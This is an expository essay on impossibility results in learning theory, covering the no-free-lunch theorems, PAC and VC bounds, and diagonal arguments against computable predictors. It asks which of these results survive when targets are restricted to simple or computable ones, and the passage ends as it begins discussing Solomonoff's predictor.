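# Which impossibility results about AI reliability survive restriction to realistic worlds

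## What an impossibility proof assumes about the world

An impossibility result in artificial intelligence (AI) is a proof that no method of a stated kind can meet a stated standard. Researchers have proved such results about learning from data, the truthfulness of language models, detecting deception and checking that a program is safe. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty, a few of which still lack a rigorous proof. New results keep appearing, such as *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (November 2026).

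The conclusion of a correct impossibility proof is guaranteed only if its premises hold, and those include assumptions about what the world may contain. Many of these proofs assume that the truth can be any function, or that an imaginary opponent can choose it after inspecting the AI system. Real questions seldom come from such an opponent, and grammar, physics and medicine have structure. A proof that requires a world without structure may have little bearing on a system that will never encounter one. The relevance to real systems varies from proof to proof, and assessing it requires a few terms.

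### The order of "every" and "there is"

The target function is the true rule from inputs to correct outputs. A learner is any procedure that uses examples to produce a rule, with the aim of matching the target function. The target class is the set of target functions that are possible under a theorem's assumptions. According to most impossibility theorems about learning, for every learner there is a target function in the class on which it fails.

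Suppose there are four inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner sees the correct answers to three. Two targets fit those three answers, and they differ only on the fourth input. Every learner will therefore get the fourth input wrong under one of the two targets, and which target that is depends on the learner's answer.

Swapping the two phrases gives a much stronger claim, that there is a target on which every learner fails. This is false in the example, because for any target f, the learner that ignores its data and always outputs f is perfect on f. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) makes the same point about its own version of the theorem, where the task that one learner fails on is trivial for another.

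The stronger claim can hold once a theorem requires the methods it covers to be programs. A function is computable if some program outputs its value and halts on every input. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program halts with the correct answer on every input. Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops on a given input, is undecidable. Every program fails on this one fixed target, either answering some input wrongly or running forever on it. Always outputting f does not work here, because no program for f exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) gives Turing's proof, a diagonal argument, which builds a target that differs from the first program on one input, from the second on another, and so on. Restricting the world to computable targets excludes the halting problem, but it does not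 affect the result for the learner with four inputs, since both of its possible targets are computable.

Some theorems are about average performance rather than the existence of a bad case. If yes and no are equally likely on the fourth input, every learner gets it wrong half the time. The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to learning in general. Averaged over all problems with equal weight, all learning methods perform equally well. Such an average implies that every learner has targets it does badly on, and that these targets are common. But the average requires a choice of weights, and weighting all problems equally is a strong assumption because it gives a table of random answers as much weight as a rule that anyone could write down.

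Under any other weighting, a learner can benefit from inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some functions over others that fit the same data. The learner that always outputs f has an extreme bias. It performs perfectly in the world where f is the true function, but very badly in most other worlds.

### How many examples a restricted world requires

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning relates a restriction on the world to the number of examples a learner needs. The framework goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which also required learning to take a reasonable number of computing steps; the version here counts only examples. The learner receives random examples from some source and outputs a rule. The rule may be wrong on at most a share ε of new inputs from the same source, except that, with probability at most δ, the examples may be so unrepresentative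 that the rule does worse. A class H of functions is PAC learnable if, for any positive ε and δ, a single finite number of examples is enough for every target function in H and every source.

For a finite class the number is easy to derive. Assume that the target is in H, and let the learner pick any function in H that fits all its examples. A function with an error rate above ε fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad functions, where |H| is the number of functions in the class, so the chance that even one of them fits everything is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This chance is at most δ as soon as

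m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε = δ = 0.01, meaning at most 1% error with 99% confidence, roughly 1,850 examples suffice for a class of 2^20 functions (about a million), since ln |H| is about 13.9 and ln(1/δ) about 4.6. The class of all yes-or-no functions on 1,000 inputs has 2^1000 members, so ln |H| is about 693 and the bound rises to about 70,000 examples. If the source produces all inputs equally often, the learner will have seen each one about seventy times by then, so it is only looking answers up.

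Counting the functions in a class is a crude way to measure it, and it fails for infinite classes. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. Consider the rules that answer yes to every number below some cut-off and no to the rest. These rules can give either answer on a single number, but none can answer no to the smaller of two numbers and yes to the larger, so the class has VC dimension 1 even though it is infinite. Rules that answer yes only inside an interval have VC dimension 2, because they can label two numbers in every way but cannot answer yes, no, yes on three increasing numbers.

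A class of yes-or-no functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples it needs grows at least in proportion to that dimension. This is because, if the class can label some set of 2m inputs in every way, a learner with m examples has seen at most half of them, and the opponent can still choose the other answers freely without leaving the class. All yes-or-no functions on 1,000 inputs have VC dimension 1,000, so learning them does take many examples, even if the 70,000 in the calculation is more than the minimum.

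These guarantees require two conditions. Test inputs must come from the same source as the training inputs, each drawn independently of the others, so the guarantees don't cover a system that learned from one population of questions and is then used on another. The target must also lie in H. If it might not, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David guarantee only an error rate within ε of that of the best function in H, and their bound for the class of 2^20 functions rises from about 1,850 examples to about 383,000.

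For each number of examples, PAC learning considers the worst combination of target and source, so the worst-case world can change as the learner gathers more data. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) fixes the world first and then lets the data grow. The class of all functions on an infinite set of inputs is not PAC learnable, but under this order a single learner can have an expected error that tends to zero in every world, given mild technical conditions. However, no learner can guarantee how fast the error will fall for this class. The paper proves that, trivial cases aside, the best achievable rate for any class is exponential, proportional to 1/n for n examples, or arbitrarily slow.

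Hanneke (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, allowed noisy labels and found four possible rates instead of the previous three. For predicting numerical values, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, found a method that does best under both orders when the class is finite. For countably infinite classes, they proved that a learner must give up some of one guarantee to get more of the other.

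### Simple, computable, consistent, learnable

Someone who doubts that a proof applies to the real world can appeal to any of four restrictions on the truth.

The truth is simple if a short program produces it. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so the targets they produce form a finite class and the PAC bound applies. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most a billion bits can implement. For that class, the bound is about 69 billion examples at 1% error and 99% confidence. Having few adjustable parameters does not guarantee simplicity in this sense. The rule "yes where sin(θx) is positive" has a single parameter, θ, but the class of all such rules has infinite VC dimension because θ can have as many digits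 as the opponent likes.

The truth is computable if some program, of any length, halts on every input with the correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that almost all sets of whole numbers are undecidable, because there are uncountably many sets but only countably many programs. Requiring the truth to be computable therefore excludes most possible truths, but the class that remains is still too large for PAC learning. Any finite table of answers extends to a computable function, so computable functions can label any finite set of inputs in every possible way.

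The truth is consistent if true statements never contradict one another and everything that follows logically from them is also true. Learnability, unlike the other three, is a property of a whole class of targets, and it requires the class to have finite VC dimension.

None of these implies all the others. Simple truths are computable, and the class of them is learnable, but a very short program can label every statement true, including contradictions. The true statements of arithmetic are consistent, but no program decides them, which follows from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Consistency also doesn't connect logically independent statements. Every sequence of heads and tails in a thousand coin tosses is consistent, so a learner who knows half of the results can infer nothing about the rest from consistency alone.

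A class can be PAC learnable even if no program can learn it, because the definition lets a learner be any mathematical function from examples to rules. For example, a class whose only member is the halting problem has VC dimension 0. A learner that always outputs that one function meets the definition, but no program can be that learner. Requiring the target functions to be computable does not solve this problem. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) presents a class of computable functions with finite VC dimension that no program can learn, even if the program may output rules from outside the class.

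With that same freedom, *Find a witness or shatter* (2023) identifies the condition under which a program can learn a class: for some k, some program can take any k + 1 inputs and output a labelling of them that no function in the class produces. Sterkenburg showed that no program can decide which classes in a computable family are learnable, unless all of them are or none are.

### Four questions for every proof

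The answers to four questions determine what a given proof implies about a realistic world.

1. What does the proof range over? It may cover every mathematical function, every program, or only programs that finish within a time limit, and it may need an endless supply of inputs. The order of "every" and "there is" belongs under this heading too.

2. Does the hard target lie inside the restricted class? A proof survives a restriction if, for every learner, the smaller class still contains a target that defeats it. To overturn the proof, someone has to produce one learner that copes with the whole smaller class. It is not enough to point out that the target in the published proof is bizarre, since a more ordinary one might serve as well. A learner that answers no to everything it has not seen fails when the truth is always yes, and few targets are simpler than that.

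3. Does the theorem bound the existence, the number or the probability of errors? These can come far apart. A learner that places a cut-off on the number line slightly too high is wrong on every number in the gap, which is infinitely many, while the chance that a new input falls in the gap may be under 1%. A theorem that every learner makes infinitely many errors is compatible with a PAC guarantee for the same learner.

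4. What extra information or permission would undo it? In the example with four inputs, one more answer removes the difficulty. So does permission to abstain, that is, to decline to answer, at the price of leaving the fourth input unanswered. In other cases more data of the same kind cannot help, because two hypotheses are observationally equivalent: they give the same results on every test available. A restriction on the world then helps only if it excludes one of the two.

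## The no-free-lunch theorem when targets are simple

Two theorems about learning from examples are called "no free lunch", and writers sometimes cite them as if they were one result. David Wolpert's, from the 1990s, concerns a learner's average performance over all possible targets. The one in *Understanding Machine Learning* concerns the worst target for each learner. Assuming that the target is simple contradicts the premise of Wolpert's theorem, but a weaker form of the worst-case theorem still holds.

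### Averaging over every target

Suppose there are ten inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen the answers to six. There are 2^4 = 16 ways to fill in the other four. Whatever the learner predicts, it makes no errors on one of these completions, one error on four, two on six, three on four, and four on one. That makes 32 errors over sixteen completions, an average of two wrong answers out of four.

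The counts are the same for a learner that extends the pattern it has seen, one that predicts the opposite and one that always answers yes. They don't depend on the six seen answers either. So every learner has an average error rate of one half on the unseen inputs over all 1,024 possible targets.

Wolpert's theorem extends this to learning problems in general, counting errors only on inputs outside the training data. He concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation is the standard practice of testing several learners on held-back data and keeping the best one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) recount in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that Wolpert's conclusion would give it no better justification than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst.

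The result depends on giving all sixteen completions equal weight, which makes the six seen answers useless as evidence about the other four. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sequence of one million 1s. Under equal weights, the next element is as likely to be 0 as 1. Rao and colleagues (1995), quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

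### A hard target for each learner

By the worst-case theorem, for any learner that sees fewer examples than half the number of inputs, there is a target and a source of examples for which its error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Another learner would make no errors on that target. The theorem does not assign probabilities to targets.

The proof uses 2m inputs and a source that produces them equally often. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of them. Averaged over all ways of labelling the 2m inputs, it gets half of the unseen ones wrong, so its overall error rate averages at least 1/4. At least one labelling must therefore give an expected error rate of 1/4 or more. Let p be the probability that the error rate reaches 1/8 on that labelling. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the expected error rate is at most p + (1 − p)/8, so p must be at least 1/7.

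This proof also averages uniformly over targets, but only to show that at least one bad target exists, so objections to uniform weights don't apply to it. The lower bound on error rises with the number of unseen inputs. If there are at least k times as many inputs as examples, some target gives an expected error rate of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), which is 49.5% for k = 100. Hirata (2025) formalised the theorem for machine checking in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

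The hard target can be computable, because it only has to label 2m inputs and any finite table of labels extends to a computable function. Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *On Learnability with Computable Learners*, introduced a version of PAC learning in which the learner is a program. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025), in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, specify that the program must halt on all inputs and output a computable function. A computable no-free-lunch theorem holds for such learners. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) credits it to Agarwal and colleagues and extends it to learners that must withstand small changes to their inputs. A program can find the hard target by running the learner on every possible training set and choosing the labelling on which the learner does worst. For m = 5, there are 1,024 labellings of ten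 inputs and 100,000 sequences of five examples, so about 102 million runs are enough.

Simplicity alone does not defeat the theorem, because the hard target that this search finds can itself be simple. A complete description of the target consists of the learner's code, the number m and a short search routine. Writing down m takes about 30 bits even when m is a billion, so if the learner's code is short, the target has low Kolmogorov complexity. *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers* (2008) also uses the idea that a target can simulate a learner that is a program. It proves the stronger result that for every such learner there is one fixed computable target on which no number of examples is enough for all sources. If the learner aims for 1% error with 99% confidence and can request as many examples as it likes, then for any limit on the number of examples, some source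 makes it exceed that limit with probability at least 0.96.

Targets built by this search are short to describe but extremely slow to compute, because a single answer can require running the learner on every possible training set. Limiting running time as well as length excludes these targets when m is large. A learner can then try every program of at most k bits for the permitted number of steps and keep one that fits the examples. This learner may be impractically slow, but the PAC guarantee for finite classes applies to it. The worst-case theorem therefore does not hold for learners that are programs when targets are simple, if "simple" means both short and reasonably fast to compute.

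### Weighting targets by their simplicity

The remedy for the averaged theorem is to change the weights. Suppose all six seen answers in the ten-input example are yes, and the all-yes completion gets half of the total weight while the other fifteen share the rest equally. A learner that predicts yes for all four unseen inputs then has an expected error rate of about 27%, compared with about 73% for one that predicts no.

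Learning from the seen answers helps only if they carry information about the unseen ones, and unequal weights over targets do not guarantee that. If the first six answers are always yes and fair coin tosses settle the last four, the weights are far from uniform, but every learner still gets half of the last four wrong on average.

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) kept Wolpert's way of counting errors and took weights with this property from the Solomonoff prior. They treated each target function as the string of its answers, listed in the order of the inputs. The prior weight of a string is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with that string when coin tosses determine the bits of its program. A program of ℓ bits contributes 2^(−ℓ) to this probability, so strings with short programs receive most of the weight.

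Their first result is that some learner has an expected error rate below 1/2 under these weights, rescaled to add up to one. The inputs are all strings of n bits, and the learner has seen the answers for all but k of them, where k stays fixed as n grows. If every seen answer was yes, the learner predicts yes for the rest. Otherwise it gives the same answer for all k unseen inputs, using whichever of yes and no has the lower expected error across all cases where at least one seen answer was no. The error rates of "always yes" and "always no" add up to one, so the lower of the two is at most 1/2.

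The advantage comes from the case where every seen answer was yes. A program that prints yes forever has a fixed length, so the all-yes target has at least some fixed weight δ > 0 however large n is. Only 2^k − 1 other targets agree with it on all the seen inputs. A program for any of those must specify where the exceptions are, so their combined weight tends to zero as n grows. The expected error rate is at most (1 − δ)/2 plus their combined weight, and this bound is below 1/2 for large n.

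Lattimore and Hutter rightly call this result "extremely weak", because the guaranteed advantage comes from a single constant target. It still shows that some learners do better than others under at least one way of averaging over targets.

Their second result is more useful. It limits the errors of a learner that chooses the simplest function consistent with all its examples, where the simplest function is the one computed by the shortest program. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each input goes into the training set. The record of those tosses is random, so no program can describe it in much less than one bit per input. But the chosen function matches the target on every training example, so any input where the two disagree must have been left out of the training set. Anyone who knew both functions could work out the tosses for those inputs, so each error shortens the description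 of the record by one bit. Describing both functions takes at most twice as many bits as describing the target, because the chosen function is no more complex than the target. If the learner made more errors than that number of bits, the record would have an impossibly short description.

The number of errors is therefore at most about twice the target's complexity in bits, apart from a few constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 each. For example, suppose the inputs are all 20-bit strings, about a million of them, and the target has a complexity of 1,000 bits. A learner that sees roughly half the inputs makes at most some 2,000 to 3,000 errors on the other half, an error rate under 1%. When the training set is a small share of the inputs, the error rate is at most about twice the target's complexity divided by the number of examples.

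Choosing the training set at random is essential. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of classifying the sixteen four-bit strings by their first bit. If a learner is trained on the first eight strings in numerical order, the correct answer is 0 every time. The simplest function that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. Even in a simple world, a learner that prefers simple functions can fail completely when it is trained on examples from one region and tested on another.

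No program can carry out this learner's search exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. So the second result doesn't conflict with the existence of simple targets that are hard for computable learners. Lattimore and Hutter suggest approximating the search with ordinary compression software.

### Are real data and neural networks simple?

A preference for simple functions helps only if the functions worth learning are simple. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) argues that a neural network's bias towards simplicity may improve predictions on structured data but is likely to make them worse on more random data. Whether real data are simple and whether networks prefer simple functions are empirical questions, and Goldblum and colleagues ran experiments on both.

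They first proved that if labels are uniformly random, then with high probability no classifier with a short program fits them much better than chance. For example, a classifier of one million bits can reduce its average prediction penalty on 100 million random yes-or-no labels by only about 1% compared with guessing. The penalty is cross-entropy, which is high when a classifier gives the correct label a low probability.

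Real data sets are far from uniformly random. The compression program bzip2 reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, but only to 836.7 megabytes after the data were randomly shuffled. The LibriSpeech audio collection compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes when shuffled. If the reviews were uniformly random, the probability of compressing them this much would be below 10^(−1,292,913,987). This excludes only complete randomness, which nobody expects of English text.

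The no-free-lunch theorems are about labels, so a second experiment is more relevant. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels, storing each network in compressed form along with corrections to its predictions. For most of the data tables they tried, and for the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this took much less space than listing the labels directly. They also rearranged data tables, such as those on airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images with one pixel for each feature. Networks designed for photographs still predicted the labels well, though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. A guarantee based on the compressed size of these networks accounted for most of their accuracy.

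To test language models, the researchers generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for instance, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, had a stronger bias towards simple sequences than the much smaller models.

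GPT-3 was trained on a huge amount of text, so this preference might have come entirely from training. To check, the researchers generated 100,000 sequences of length 100 from each of several versions of the older GPT-2, some trained and some with random parameters. In their shorter GPT-2 tests, they had defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the block that produces it by repetition. Uniformly random sequences had an average complexity of 98.36, and sequences from the untrained networks averaged 98.00, 97.99 and 98.00. After training, the averages were 60.81, 48.41 and 46.34, in order of increasing model size.

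All these differences are statistically significant, but the untrained networks differ from coin tosses by less than half a percent. On this measure, nearly all of the preference comes from training on structured text. Repetition is also a narrow form of simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues cite proofs that simpler networks with yes-or-no inputs favour functions that give nearly all inputs the same answer, or whose answers rarely change when one input changes. These proofs are evidence that a network's design contributes something to the preference. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) belongs to the same line of research.

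A target can also have a short program, and so be very simple by Kolmogorov's measure, yet be impossible for a particular neural network to compute. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this prevents them from implementing many short algorithms that would generalise well.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether each problem needs its own specially chosen learner, as people often infer from the theorems. They combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger one, ViT-B/16, and penalised use of the larger one. The combination scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on the much larger ImageNet collection, matching the better network on each. On CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0%, about three points below GoogLeNet alone.

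They also calculated that if the best of 100 million models is chosen using 20,000 validation examples, the estimate of its error rate will be off by less than 3.4 percentage points, with over 99% probability. Their formula actually gives 2.4. The calculation assumes nothing about the target, so it also holds in Wolpert's uniform world. But in that world, no way of selecting or combining models beats chance on unseen inputs, on average, so an accurate estimate of the chosen model's error rate would be of little use.

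Goldblum and colleagues describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept, and acknowledge that mathematics cannot establish facts about the distribution of real data sets. Compression gives only an upper limit on complexity, so the true complexity could be much lower. People also collect and publish data sets mainly for problems they expect someone to solve, and these may be simpler than the problems a deployed system encounters. Compression cannot correct for this selection effect.

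### What the restriction leaves in place

A learner needs fewer examples when the world is restricted to simple targets, but it still needs some. The worst-case theorem applies within any restricted class, with a limit set by the class's VC dimension, d. For every learner that has at most d/2 examples, there is a target in the class and a distribution over inputs for which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, the same figures as in the unrestricted theorem.

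For programs of at most k bits, the VC dimension is close to k, since a program can use almost all its bits to store a table of answers. If the target could be any program of up to a billion bits, just under half a billion examples are not enough for some targets. Because simplicity is a matter of degree, a guarantee for "simple" targets is of little use unless it specifies a maximum program length.

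A learner still needs some inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker form of Wolpert's theorem that doesn't require a uniform average: every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. A preference for short programs is one such bias, but the length of the shortest program for a function depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer alters these lengths by at most a constant, which matters little for large problems but can determine which of two functions counts as simpler in small ones. Lattimore and Hutter say that their sixteen-string example is not strictly reliable for this reason, and that the problem disappears for natural choices of computer above about 1,000 inputs.

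### Is the assumption of simplicity circular?

Wolpert says that some algorithms do better than others in practice because real problems are not uniformly distributed. His claim is about what anyone can prove without assumptions about the target. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry per target. Roughly, one vector describes how the learner does on each target and the other how probable each target is. A learner does well when the two are aligned, and nothing in its design guarantees that they are. Wolpert extends the argument to scientists. If two scientists choose between hypotheses by different fixed methods, there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's choice to the other's.

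Wolpert replied to critics of the uniform average that other weights could just as easily favour a bad algorithm as a good one. He held that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the true weights suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of proof is Wolpert's. His claim that algorithms are equivalent rests on a particular distribution over possible worlds, and he has given no reason to believe in that distribution, or to believe that any such distribution exists. Averaging over all possible distributions would require a further distribution over them, which would need the same justification.

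Their main objection is that many standard methods require the user to supply a model, meaning a class of candidate functions, as well as data. Such a method's guarantee is relative to that class. For example, empirical risk minimisation picks the candidate with the fewest errors on n examples. Its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln |F| / 2n), where |F| is the number of candidates. With about a million candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. A method that picks the candidate with the most errors comes equally close to the worst candidate. Given the same model, the first method is provably better than the second, whatever the source of the examples.

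Wolpert's average is compatible with this guarantee. If the target is a uniformly random function on a very large set of inputs, almost every candidate in a modest class has an error rate near one half. The best and worst candidates are then equally useless, as are the two methods that find them. The guarantee has practical value only when the class contains a good function, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of class needs its own justification.

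A general claim that the world is simple seems the obvious candidate, but justifying it from past experience requires induction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the uniform assumption misguided and say it "seems absurd" for real situations. If every raven so far has been black, few people think the next is as likely to be white as black. They argue that every scientist relies on a bias towards simplicity and structure, which has worked well. But they also report the standard objection, which goes back to David Hume, that past success supports future success only if the future resembles the past, which is the point in dispute. The compression experiments face the same objection, because they show only that the data sets collected so far are simple, and concluding that the next one will be simple too requires an inductive step.

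Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer to do without a universal principle. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, Hume was wrong to conclude that they all need the same one. A doctor predicting the course of a disease and an engineer predicting metal fatigue rely on different local facts, which other people can examine. This replaces the circle with a regress, since each local assumption rests on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have stopped the regress, but they conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems do not change Hume's problem of induction and add no special problem for machine learning.

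AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, responds to the claim that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general artificial intelligence by noting that a system has to perform well in only one universe, ours. This reply works against the theorem that averages over all possible targets with equal weight, because anyone who trusts physics or medicine to predict unseen cases has already rejected equal weights. But it doesn't show that any particular system is reliable, since the system's bias may fit most of our universe and still fail on the questions someone asks it.

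## Learning every computable target

A guarantee for simple targets requires a maximum program length, and nobody knows the right one for the real world. Assuming only that the target is computable removes the need for a maximum, but for every learner that is itself a program, there is a computable target on which it never stops making mistakes.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

The argument is easiest to follow for sequence prediction. A predictor sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and guesses each bit before seeing it. Suppose the predictor is a program that always halts. An opponent runs this program on no data and makes the first bit the opposite of its guess. The opponent then runs it on that first bit, makes the second bit the opposite of the new guess, and continues in the same way. The predictor is wrong on every bit. The sequence is computable because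 the opponent's procedure is itself a program, which finds the thousandth bit by running the predictor a thousand times.

For example, a predictor might guess whichever bit has occurred more often so far, and 0 when there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the first bit of the sequence that defeats it is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. The counts are now tied, so it guesses 0 and the third bit is 1. The sequence keeps alternating in this way, and most other predictors would learn it quickly.

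The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. According to Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam took Carnap to be trying to specify a "universal learning machine". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, reduces the argument to two conditions that no method can meet together: being computable and eventually detecting every computable pattern. Xu and colleagues later applied the same argument to language models.

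Predicting with probabilities does not avoid the problem, since the opponent can choose whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. Leshem (2026) proves in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* that the predictor's expected error is at least 1/3 on every bit, even if the opponent can compute the probabilities only to within 1/6. Another computable predictor makes no errors on the same sequence.

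This failure is more severe than the one in the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem, where a learner could eventually look up all the answers. Here more data never help, even though the target is fixed and the data are unlimited.

The cause is that the predictor must be a program. There are only countably many programs, so an infinite list of all computable sequences exists. A predictor with access to this list could always predict from the first sequence on it that agreed with the data so far, and would eventually stop making mistakes. But no program can produce such a list. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) gives a short diagonal proof for functions with whole-number values, which also works for bits. If a program could output any bit of any sequence on the list, another program could reverse the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second and so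 on, producing a computable sequence that is missing from the list.

A program can list all programs, but some of them run forever without producing their next bit. Removing those would require solving the halting problem.

### Learning from a list

Learning becomes possible if a program can list the targets, meaning that for any numbers n and x, it halts and outputs bit x of the n-th target. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967, and *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, by Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks, gives the proof. The learner predicts using the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the data so far. Each mistake eliminates at least one candidate and never the true one, so the learner makes at most n − 1 mistakes on the n-th target. It cannot tell when it has made its last mistake. This learner needs to see every bit, whereas the learners in Gold's work on languages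 see only true examples.

For example, a learner might have a list of eight sequences. Sequences 1 to 7 each have a single 1, in the place that matches the sequence's number, and 0s everywhere else. Sequence 8 has only 0s. If sequence 8 is the true one, the learner first follows sequence 1 and wrongly guesses 1 in place 1. It then follows sequence 2 and wrongly guesses 1 in place 2. It makes seven such mistakes before it reaches sequence 8.

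A majority vote among the remaining candidates does much better. In place 1, seven of the eight candidates have a 0, which is correct. The majority is also correct in places 2 to 6. By place 7, only sequences 7 and 8 remain, and they differ there, so the vote makes no mistakes if ties go to 0. If the target were any of the other seven sequences, the vote would make one mistake.

Whenever a majority vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates are wrong and drop out, so a list of eight can cause at most log2(8) = 3 mistakes. On an infinite list the candidates cannot all have equal votes, so each gets a weight, and the weights add up to one. Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, but the true target keeps its weight w, so there can be at most log2(1/w) mistakes. A program can only approximate the sum of infinitely many weights, but Freivalds and colleagues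 show that this raises the limit by at most one mistake.

If the n-th candidate has weight 1/(n(n + 1)), the millionth target causes at most 40 mistakes, compared with up to 999,999 for the learner that follows the first consistent candidate. Weights that decrease more slowly reduce the limit to log2(n) plus terms that grow far more slowly, and log2(n) is about 20 for the millionth target. This result goes back to *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (Barzdiņš and Freivald, 1972). No method can do much better on every list, because if a list contains every string of k bits, each followed by endless 0s, an opponent can choose the opposite of any predictor's first k predictions and still produce a sequence on the list.

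The method also works for machines that respond to inputs. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and, at each step, reads an input letter and produces an output. Freivalds and colleagues report that a weighted vote learns to predict any automaton with *k* states and *a* input letters after about (*a* − 1) × *k* × log2(*k*) mistakes. For 1,000 states and two letters, that is roughly 10,000 mistakes.

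The drawback is computing time. Podnieks (1977) proved in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies* that strategies with the optimal number of mistakes can need about 2^(2^(cm)) steps to make the m-th prediction, where c is a constant.

### Why the defeating sequence is never on the list

A learner that works from a list is a program, so the opponent can construct a sequence that defeats it. This does not contradict Gold's theorem, because the sequence is not on the list. In the example with eight sequences, the learner that follows the first consistent candidate guesses 1 seven times, so the opponent's first seven bits are all 0. The learner then follows sequence 8 and guesses 0, so the eighth bit is 1. No sequence on the list begins with seven 0s and a 1. Adding such a sequence would create a new learner, which a different sequence would defeat.

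Lists can still be very large. Leshem mentions several families of predictors that a program can list. One is the primitive recursive predictors, which use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Another is all predictors that can be proved to always halt using the standard axioms of arithmetic. No such family includes every computable predictor, but few people would deliberately rely on a program that nobody could prove would halt.

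The truth may also be noisy, or absent from the list. For these cases, Leshem constructs a computable predictor that averages the forecasts of all primitive recursive predictors, giving less weight to those with more errors so far. On every sequence, its average error in the long run is no higher than that of any predictor it averages. Over a million bits, it makes at most about 5,400 more expected errors than the predictor numbered 10, or 0.54% of the bits. Leshem also proves that no primitive recursive predictor can have this long-run guarantee.

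Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, prove that in one demanding setting a learner can succeed only if a list that includes all the targets exists. An opponent asks for yes-or-no answers on inputs in any order and can change the target, as long as all the answers revealed so far fit some function in the target class. A program that halts on all data can guarantee finitely many mistakes on every run exactly when some program can list a family of functions containing the class and all its limits. A limit is a function that, up to any given point, agrees with some member of the class.

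Running the learner on every possible finite set of examples produces a list of the functions it predicts with, and this list includes every possible target. Limits of targets matter because the opponent can change targets. A program can list all the functions with finitely many yes answers, but every function is a limit of these, so the opponent can contradict the learner forever.

A learner can succeed without a list of the possible targets if it is allowed to run forever on data that no target in the class would produce. Zeugmann and Zilles discuss self-describing functions, whose first value is the number of a program that computes the whole function. No program can list all of these functions, but a learner can read the first value and run that program. If the target is not self-describing, the program may never halt, and the learner may never produce an answer.

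### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that is successful on every computable sequence. It uses the prior that Lattimore and Hutter applied to the no-free-lunch theorem. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the weight of the data followed by a 1, divided by the weight of the data alone. (A small correction is necessary for programs that stop producing output.)

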